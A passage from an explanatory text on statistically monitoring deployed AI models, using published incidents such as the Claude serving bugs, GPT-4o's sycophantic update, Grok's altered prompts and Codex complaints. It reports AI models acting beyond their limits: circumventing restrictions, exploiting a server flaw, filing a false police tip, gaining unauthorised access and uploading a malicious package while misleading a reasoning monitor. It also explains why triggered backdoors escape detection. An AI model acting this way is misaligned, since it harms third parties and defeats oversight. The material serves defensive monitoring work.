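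OpenAI's system for monitoring its own research models has a more disruptive final step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that detectors check the models' internal activity at every token and pass concerns to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alarms, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule limits harm during an investigation, but it also means pausing harmless work when the teams can't rule out a false alarm in time. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before the human response.

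A full investigation can cost far more than the $5,000 in the example. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a hack by a large group of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. Using AI analysts also left METR's staff unsure how far to trust the results. The news site OpenTools reports in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* that AI auditors in one study produced three false alarms for every two real catches.

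### The cost of raising the threshold

Raising the threshold on a Shewhart chart to reduce false alarms can greatly delay detection. In the example, moving the limit from 20 flags to 22 cuts false alarms from one every 290 days to one every 1,430, but the average delay in detecting a rise to 13 flags a day grows from 23 days to 71. During those extra 48 days, the product would produce about 144 more harmful conversations than usual. A CUSUM could achieve the same reduction in false alarms with its delay growing from 9 days to about 12.

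Raising the threshold delays the detection of small changes most. With a CUSUM, the tenfold increase in ARL0 from 290 to 2,900 days adds 19 days to the delay in detecting a rise to 11.5 flags, compared with 5 days for a rise to 13. A small change does less harm each day, but it may continue for much longer.

Making investigations cheaper is often a better solution. Suppose an automated check can settle most alarms by rerunning the judge and a set of probes, which reduces the average cost of an investigation from $5,000 to $500. At $200 per harmful conversation, the best ARL0 falls from 1,250 days to 125, and the detection delay falls from about 12 days to 7. The team gets ten times as many false alarms but spends the same amount on them each year. This works only if the automated check rarely dismisses a real change.

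A team that raises a threshold sees the number of alarms fall immediately, but it may never learn which changes it missed. It may then raise the threshold again after the next false alarm. Regular tests can show how long the team would take to detect a real change. For example, the team can add three stored harmful conversations a day to a copy of its data and count the days until the alarm goes off. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. If the delay is longer than the team will accept, the threshold is too high, even if it produces few false alarms.

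## Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows that a measure has moved, but not why. In the earlier worked example, a CUSUM of daily flags raised an alarm on day 8, after the average had risen from 10 flags a day to about 13. The cause could have been a new version of the model, a stricter judge, a different mix of users or chance. The team should first rule out the explanations that are quickest to check, because otherwise it can spend days studying the model when the change was in the judge. If the harm is serious, the team can undo recent changes at once and look for the cause afterwards, as long as it keeps a copy of the faulty version to study.

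### Checking the judge and the inputs

The team first checks the measurement by rescoring conversations from the baseline period with today's judge. If it flags more of them than before, the judge has changed. If it doesn't, the team checks the logging next. A jump in the number of logged conversations suggests that the software is recording some of them twice, while a jump in the share that end abruptly suggests that it is losing parts of them.

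Next, the team replays old prompts through the current product. If the judge flags the new replies about as often as the old ones, the product probably handles the same requests as it did before, and a change in users is more likely. If it flags them more often, something between the prompt and the reply has changed. To narrow down the cause, the team sends the same prompts directly to the model, without the product's own software. A change that appears only through the product points to its settings, tools or system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), while one that also appears in the direct test points to the model or the servers that run it.

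The team can also correct live data for a change in users by reweighting it to the old mix:

adjusted rate = Σ (group's old share of traffic × group's new rate)

In the earlier example, security researchers sent 10% of requests, and the model refused 11% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's, or 2.0% overall. Suppose researchers now send 20% of requests, and the model still refuses 11% of theirs but 1.5% of everyone else's, so the overall rate is 3.4%. With the old mix of users, the overall rate would now be 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2.45%. The change in users therefore accounts for 0.95 points of the 1.4-point rise, leaving 0.45 points to explain. Reweighting like this corrects only for groups that the team records. If ordinary users begin to ask riskier questions, the resulting rise in refusals will look like a change in the model.

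### Matching the start date to the deployment log

The CUSUM's estimate of the start date is the day after the sum last stood at zero, which is day 1 in the example. This estimate is rough, and for a rise from 10 flags to 13, the true start can easily be a week away. The possible error grows with the inverse square of the shift, so it is about four times as large for a change half the size.

The team then searches its deployment log, which records every change put into service, for entries around that date. A company that deploys three changes a day will have about 45 entries within a week either side, so a deployment near that date is only a possible cause. The pattern of the shift in behaviour helps narrow the list. A jump within an hour is consistent with a single deployment or a broken machine, while a rise in stages is consistent with a gradual rollout, in which engineers send a growing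 share of traffic to a new version. A slow rise without steps is more typical of changing users.

If nothing in the log explains the alarm, a supplier may have caused it. A customer can't read its provider's log, but it can check the provider's status page and see whether the results of its own probe tests for silent updates changed at about the same time.

### Splitting the data and confirming the cause

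The remaining possible causes usually affect different users, so the team splits the data by platform, software version, server type and user group. A change to the model's weights should affect behaviour on every platform that serves the model. A change in behaviour on only one type of server suggests a fault in the hardware or serving software, and a change in only one version of the product suggests a bug in that version. If only one user group is affected, the cause may be a feature that only that group uses.

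OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose further with later models. When OpenAI split the traffic by personality setting, it found that the "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of the traffic. This led researchers to a training reward for nerdy style, which scored replies with creature words higher than those without them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

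The split was a clue but did not fully explain the increase. During training, mentions of goblins had also increased in replies produced without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

The last step is to test the suspected cause on fresh data. A team that tries 200 splits at the 5% level will find about ten apparent causes by chance, so the conversations that suggested a cause can't also confirm it. The most convincing test is to reverse the suspected change for a random half of the traffic and see whether the flag rate falls only there. This can be slow, because distinguishing a flag rate of 0.65% from one of 0.5% with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 40,000 conversations in each half, or 40 days of traffic at 2,000 conversations a day. Reversing the change for everyone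 is quicker but less convincing, because an unusually high run of days tends to be followed by lower ones anyway.

When a set of changes or a long system prompt may have caused the alarm, engineers often use ablation, removing one part at a time and measuring the effect. This works well when one part causes most of the problem. If two parts are harmful only in combination, removing either one will appear to fix the problem, and testing each separately before release will not reveal it.

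### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in serving made Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells access directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The faults overlapped in time but differed in their symptoms and in the models they affected.

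| Fault | Started | Models affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and code had obvious syntax errors |
| Token-selection bug | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

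The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent more short requests to the wrong machines. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic found early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent.

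### Why a fault in 0.8% of requests is hard to see

Suppose a grader normally finds that 5% of replies fail, and the team wants an 80% chance that a faulty period will cross a three-sigma limit. If p₀ is the normal failure rate and p₁ the rate during the fault, the number of graded requests it needs is

n = [(3√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 0.84 gives 80% power, because a normally distributed result has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.

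A fault that affects 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate from 5% to 5.76% if every affected request fails, but only to 5.04% if affected requests fail twice as often as usual.

| Share of requests affected | Graded requests needed if all affected requests fail | Graded requests needed if they fail twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 12,500 | 4.4 million |
| 16% | 43 | 11,300 |
| 100% (one group of servers) | 1 | 330 |

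A team that grades 2,000 requests a day would need about six days to grade 12,500 and six years to grade 4.4 million. Anthropic gives no failure rate for misrouted requests in its account, but says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The true effect on a graded task may therefore have been closer to the right-hand column.

Even grading every request might not have been enough to detect the rise from 5% to 5.04%. If the true failure rate also varies between days with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, as in the earlier example of overdispersion, the average over the 24 days from August 5 to August 29 has a standard error of about 0.04 points. The rise is no larger than that error.

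The bottom row of the table shows how splitting requests by server would have helped. All the misrouted short requests went to servers meant for long inputs, so every short request sampled from those servers would have been affected. The team could then have detected a doubled failure rate by grading about 330 requests. It wouldn't have known in advance which servers to watch, so it would have had to watch them all. With ten groups of servers, and limits wide enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, it would have needed about 440 requests from each group, or 4,400 in total. That is a thousandth of the number needed without the split. Comparing servers on the same day also cancels most of the variation between days.

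For this to work, the team has to sample each group of servers separately. If it sampled all requests at random, it would have to grade about 41,000 to include 330 misrouted ones. Counting the short requests that reached the long-input servers would have taken even less work, because it needs no grader. That count should normally be close to zero, so it has almost no noise.

A narrow measure would also have worked well for the output corruption. If one English reply in 100,000 normally contains stray Thai or Chinese characters and a fault raises this to one in 1,000, 5,000 replies will include about five of them instead of the expected 0.05.

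### Dating and isolating the faults

Negative reports about Claude rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't connect the two at first. It later said it had lacked a clear way to link online reports to its recent changes. Matching the dates would have pointed to the right system but not to the original fault, a routing error that was already more than three weeks old. The load-balancing change had only made that error more common, so undoing the change would have reduced the harm without fixing the error.

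The output corruption and the token-selection bug began within a day or so of each other, so dates alone couldn't have separated them either. The symptoms and affected models were more informative. The split by platform was also useful, because neither fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The same models were running normally on those platforms, which suggests a fault in Anthropic's own serving system rather than in the weights.

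The token-selection bug was unusually hard to confirm. A workaround that Anthropic added for a related problem in December 2024 had unintentionally hidden a deeper bug in the software for Google's chips. When engineers removed the workaround in August, the bug began to affect users. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. This was sensible because the reversal was easy, but the bug's role in Sonnet 4's problems remains unproven.

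Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It developed new ones that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live servers. It also added a deployment test for unexpected characters. Its privacy controls had kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed, so it promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

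InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who found it striking that the remedy was mainly more evaluations, with no sign of unit tests. A unit test checks one piece of code against a known correct answer, so it has no sampling noise. Hearn's point applies well to the token-selection bug, because a test could compare the fast approximate method with an exact one. But the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the test would have had to include those. A unit test of token selection would also have missed the routing error, so checks on live servers are still necessary.

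### Three product changes in Claude Code

Between March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again reported worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
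- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. It removed this on April 20.

Anthropic quickly confirmed that its programming interface, which gives customers direct access to the models, was unaffected. This ruled out the model weights and the servers as the cause and pointed to the product's software. But each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they resembled a broad, inconsistent decline. As in 2025, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor use by its own staff reproduced the problems.

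The bug that cleared old reasoning had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of how the server queued messages, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the version customers used, and took more than a week to find the cause. A replay is reliable only if it matches the affected users' software version and settings, including any experiments.

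The bug also had an effect that was easier to measure than forgetfulness. It cleared the reasoning, so the system couldn't reuse stored computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The system can count exactly how often resumed sessions fail to reuse stored computation, and a chart of that rate might have revealed the bug earlier.

Engineers found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means a fall from, say, 70% to 67%, a simple comparison would need about 3,750 attempts with each prompt to detect it with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Agents' success rates can also vary by this much from run to run, so it is unsurprising that several weeks of internal testing had missed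 the drop.

The reasoning-effort change was different because Anthropic already knew about it. Its tests had shown slightly worse results in exchange for much shorter waits, and it told users about the change in the product. Anthropic misjudged what users wanted, and no control chart could have corrected that.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version. It will give changes that could reduce answer quality a longer trial period and release them gradually, which also makes it easier to tell when their effects began.

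### An update to GPT-4o that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results had generally looked good in tests on fixed datasets and in A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the favourable numbers and released the update.

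This change was easy to date because OpenAI had made it only days earlier, but it had lacked a suitable measure. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the A/B tests partly measured whether users liked the replies. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so one of the measures used to approve the model was close to something its training had rewarded. Testing more users would have made the A/B results more precise, but they still would not have measured sycophancy.

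After two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the harm, and began to restore the old version the next day. It could contain the problem without knowing which part of the update had caused it. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. The ratings reward was one of them, but OpenAI did not report an ablation that isolated its effect.

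OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial and announce even small updates. Letting testers' impressions block a release will cause some false alarms, since experts often disagree about tone. False alarms do less harm before release than after, because the team can investigate while users still have the old version.

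### Altered instructions in Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, had two widely reported failures in 2025. In May it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat published, blames an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Someone had bypassed the company's review process. The Decoder notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

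xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, adding checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and setting up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss. Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally reintroduced old instructions. xAI noticed the problem the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours in all. By ablation, its engineers traced the behaviour to lines that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

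Outsiders had reason to suspect a different change. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The two changes were similar and came within a few days of each other, so timing alone can't show which one was responsible, or whether both were. xAI's experiments are better evidence, but outsiders couldn't repeat them without the same software and prompts.

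The public record of prompts didn't settle the question either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the blamed line about political correctness was absent from the published history, and suggested that the record should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. A company's private deployment log should also update automatically. If people fill it in by hand, it will omit unauthorised changes and may omit accidental ones, and a search for changes near the start date will then find the wrong change or none.

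### User complaints as evidence

In both Claude incidents and the May Grok incident, users complained before the company explained the problem. Complaints also prompted OpenAI's first check for goblins, although users had complained that the model was too familiar, not that it mentioned creatures. When Anthropic announced the first fixes that September in *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

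Users can notice problems that tests miss, partly because they collectively try far more tasks and each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server independently of one another, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. In the actual routing error, follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users had a series of bad replies while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the error had at least one message misrouted. The people affected notice such clusters, which are hidden in an average over all requests.

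Users are much less reliable at identifying causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that in August 2025 many users were right that Claude had become worse, but some speculated that Anthropic was limiting quality or had secretly changed its models. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand and that infrastructure bugs alone were responsible. Complaints can also continue after a repair. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users felt misled by Anthropic's earlier responses, and one doubted that the company had found all the problems.

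Complaints can rise even when investigators find no large fault. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew more complaints around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025, although neither staff use nor the main product figures showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the full-time investigation that followed. Engineers moved all staff to the same set-up as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. They evaluated every recent version of the command-line program and every type of hardware. They also modelled how hourly user retention depended on version, hardware, time of day and other factors.

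The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Results also got worse when Codex repeatedly summarised long conversations to make room for more, and people were using this feature more often. A separate bug made some replies switch language in mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if every affected session failed, a team would need to grade about 125,000 sessions to detect such a bug against an overall failure rate of 5%. The text sent to the model had also changed, with two extra newline characters, but this did not affect the model's performance.

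OpenAI's investigation missed one fault. In January 2026 a user, johnzfitch, reported it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced it to a version of the command-line program released on October 1, 2025, and gave a way to reproduce it. OpenAI had run evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty version, 0.43. It had therefore separated the results by version, as it should have, but its tests didn't detect this fault. The fault can't explain the earliest complaints, which came about two weeks before that release, but it shows that an investigation can miss a real fault.

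These cases can't show what share of complaint surges reflect a real fault. Companies are more likely to publish an investigation that found something, and the Codex report is unusual in describing one that found little. The number of complaints also depends on how many people use the product and how much publicity it has. After a release, people look harder for changes, and one popular post can prompt hundreds of others to report similar experiences. Because complaints are far from independent, ordinary control limits will give too many false alarms.

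A more reliable measure is how complaints are distributed across servers. Publicity should increase them on every server by about the same proportion, whereas a local fault increases them mainly where it occurs. If one group of servers handles 2% of traffic, about 2 of every 100 complaints should come from it. The probability of ten or more by chance is about 1 in 29,000 if the complaints are independent. The team has to allow for several complaints from one user and for differences in who uses each server, but it doesn't need to know how many complaints are normal.

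To trace a complaint to its source, each complaint must include a record of the server and software version that produced the reply. OpenAI added this record to Codex's feedback command while investigating complaints about the tool. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation to the hardware that produced it and handle more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI later set up a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use.

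## Watching for rare misbehaviour and triggered backdoors

The faults in Claude Code, GPT-4o and Grok affected enough replies for users to notice a pattern. Other failures may happen only a few times a year, or only when the input contains something very specific, and a chart of the average rate is a poor way to find them.

### Events too rare for a rate chart

Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong, such as deleting a customer's files without permission, in one of every 50,000 conversations. At 2,000 conversations a day, that is 0.04 events a day, or one every 25 days. The usual three-sigma limit is 0.04 + 3√0.04, or 0.64, so every event raises an alarm. If the team waits for two events in one day, a false alarm comes only about once every three and a half years. But a tenfold rise in the rate takes 16 days to detect on average, and two events on neighbouring days don't raise an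 alarm.

Estimating the baseline rate is a bigger problem. The team expects four events in 100 days. If it sees exactly four, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 180,000 to one in 20,000, a ninefold range.

Often the baseline contains no events at all. The chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of an event in each. Setting this to 5% gives

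p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: if a team sees no events in n trials, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A clean month of 60,000 conversations therefore rules out only rates above one in 20,000.

The rule assumes that the team would have noticed every event. If the judge catches only 60% of them, the bound rises to 5/n, or one in 12,000. The rule also assumes that the event could have happened in every trial. Conversations in which the agent had no access to files provide no evidence about file deletions.

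*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates from the company's offline monitoring. The model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. If a team found no clear dishonesty, it would need a sample of 1.5 million completions to support the second figure. A product with a million completions a day could still have nearly two clearly dishonest ones daily.

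### Charting the gaps between events

A gap chart plots the number of conversations between one event and the next. If every conversation has the same chance p of an event, the chance that the next event comes within g conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ᵍ

If an event occurs on average once per 50,000 conversations, the chance of a second event within 100 conversations of the first is about 0.2%. A team that sees such a pair has good reason to check whether both events involved the same user, tool or software version.

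Three-sigma limits don't work for gaps, because the standard deviation of the gaps is about as large as their average, which would make the lower limit negative. The team has to set the limit from the formula instead. An alarm for any gap of 100 or less gives one false alarm per 500 events, or one every 34 years at this traffic. A team that tracks 100 kinds of event, each this rare, would get a false alarm about every four months.

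A limit this strict is good for finding clusters but slow to detect a lasting increase. If the rate rises tenfold, only 2% of gaps will be that short, and the alarm will take about 50 events to go off. Combining several gaps works better. If the team accepts a false alarm every 3.2 million conversations, or a little over four years, it can raise an alarm at any single gap below about 780 conversations, which detects the tenfold rise after about eight events on average. At the same false-alarm rate, looking for three events within 10,000 conversations detects the rise after only about four. A CUSUM extends this approach by adding up the evidence from successive gaps.

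All these figures depend on the 0.2% baseline, which comes from only four past events, so the true rate could be anything from 0.05% to 0.5%. They also depend on events being independent, but someone who gets a harmful reply may well repeat the request. The team should therefore count incidents or users as well as conversations.

### When one event is enough

A gap chart needs at least two events, but sometimes the team should act after the first. Suppose each deletion costs $100,000 and suspending the agent's access to files for a day costs $5,000. At the routine rate of 0.04 deletions a day, suspension prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so it isn't worthwhile. If a deletion has just happened and the team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new fault is now causing one a day, the expected number tomorrow is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.136. Suspension then prevents $13,600 of expected harm,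 so the team should suspend access even though it thinks the deletion was probably routine.

One event is also enough when the team had thought it impossible. If an agent reaches the internet from a test environment that should have no connection, the environment is faulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when it flags unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape a test environment. This is practical because wrongly ending a test does little harm. In a customer product, most single flags for rare harms are false, so ending every flagged task would be much more disruptive.

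Acting on one event means limiting the harm and looking for the cause. It doesn't require retraining the model, which could be tampering in Deming's sense if such events occur at a stable rate.

### A false tip to the police

All of this assumes that somebody notices the event. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal work:

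- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal effects in the real world.

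In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages on July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in one tip form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The site's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it 81 days after it was sent, when Anthropic told them on October 7, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives. Anthropic itself took more than two months to find out, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It found the new cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic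 не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

No test of a rate would have shortened the delay, because there was only one tip. The tip was hard to recognise because the model's task was to do things on webpages, and submitting a form is a normal way to complete such a task, so the step may not have looked like an error. The spam filter also prevented the kind of complaint that had revealed the faults in Claude Code. A monitor had to distinguish a harmless form from one that could mislead a murder inquiry. Even searching the logs for .gov addresses would have missed this government site, whose address ends in .com.

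Anthropic had similar trouble with four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only when Anthropic assembled material for outside investigators in August.

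The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again and found no others as severe. The four incidents comprised seven test runs. If each run left one transcript, a random sample would have needed about 167 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven. Filtering for signs of internet access, which the misbehaviour required, made the search feasible.

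The results of a search like this still depend on the reviewer. When Anthropic tested new offline monitors that read the models' reasoning, they missed the worst of three incidents. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while asserting in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. Anthropic also reclassified the incidents, which it had described in July as closer to operational failures but by September considered misaligned behaviour involving biased reasoning and recklessness. That reclassification alone would have raised a count of "misaligned actions" from zero to three.

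### Forecasting rare behaviour

Behaviour can be rare because the situation that produces it is rare. When Anthropic recreated elements of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. For such behaviour, an average over all conversations mostly measures how often the situation comes up, so it is more useful to estimate how likely each particular input is to produce the behaviour.

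Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this an input's elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has a small but measurable one. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest values, and these may not appear in a small test. The researchers therefore estimate how the highest value grows with the number of queries:

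1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test set, from logprobs or from many sampled replies.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

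If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In this made-up example the factor is two-thirds, and the team has tested 1,000 queries.

| Position of the query | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
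| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

No query in the test set produces the misbehaviour even one time in 1,000, but the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces it about one time in 60.

To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions for making it. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give false reassurance. A tenfold error would change a decision based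 on a forecast of 5%, though it may not change one about a risk of one in a billion.

The probability of at least one harmful reply can be high even when no query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.003%, the chance that all the replies are harmless is only about 5%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

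*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar approach to forecast the chance that at least one of n future queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. If F is the share of queries below that level, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one query in 10,000 exceeds it, 20,000 queries have an 86% chance of including at least one that does. The paper tested its forecasts on 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to predict the risk in the other 70%. That is a much shorter extrapolation than from 900 to 90,000.

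Jones and colleagues suggest that a team could track the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecast how much longer the product can run at low risk. This would warn the team before the first harmful event, which a gap chart can't do. The team would have to sample queries repeatedly, although it can stop sampling those that are clearly not among the riskiest. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as past ones. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks that assumption, and so does a backdoor. If a trigger turns a harmless query into one that always produces the behaviour, the backdoor won't show up in the ten riskiest queries without the trigger.

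### Why a backdoor may cause no change over time

Suppose someone trains a coding model to insert a security hole whenever a file mentions a particular company. If the backdoor was there before monitoring began, the model responds to each input the same way throughout the monitoring period, so a control chart has no change to detect.

The effect on an average is also tiny if the trigger is rare. Take a product whose judge flags 0.5% of conversations, and a trigger that appears in one conversation per million and always produces a flagged reply. The overall rate is then about 0.5001%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, against a baseline that the team knows exactly, the number of conversations needed is

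n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.000001²

This is about 30 billion conversations, or 84 years of traffic at a million a day. If the true rate also varies between days by 0.2 points, as in the earlier example of overdispersion, the test would take about 25 million days, however many conversations each day had.

Random probes that lack the trigger won't reveal a backdoor, however many the team sends. Replaying real conversations might, but even at 1,000 a day for a year, there is only a 31% chance that at least one contains the trigger. Guessing an arbitrary trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different five-token strings.

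A narrow measure helps much more than extra data. Suppose the harmful output normally appears once in 100 million conversations and the trigger raises this to about once in a million. In three million conversations, the team would expect 0.03 cases without the backdoor and about three with it. If the team raises an alarm at two cases, it has an 80% chance of catching the backdoor and a 0.04% chance of a false alarm. Collecting the data takes three days instead of 84 years, but the team must anticipate the right harm and have a detector that almost never flags it wrongly.

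### What researchers have shown about backdoors

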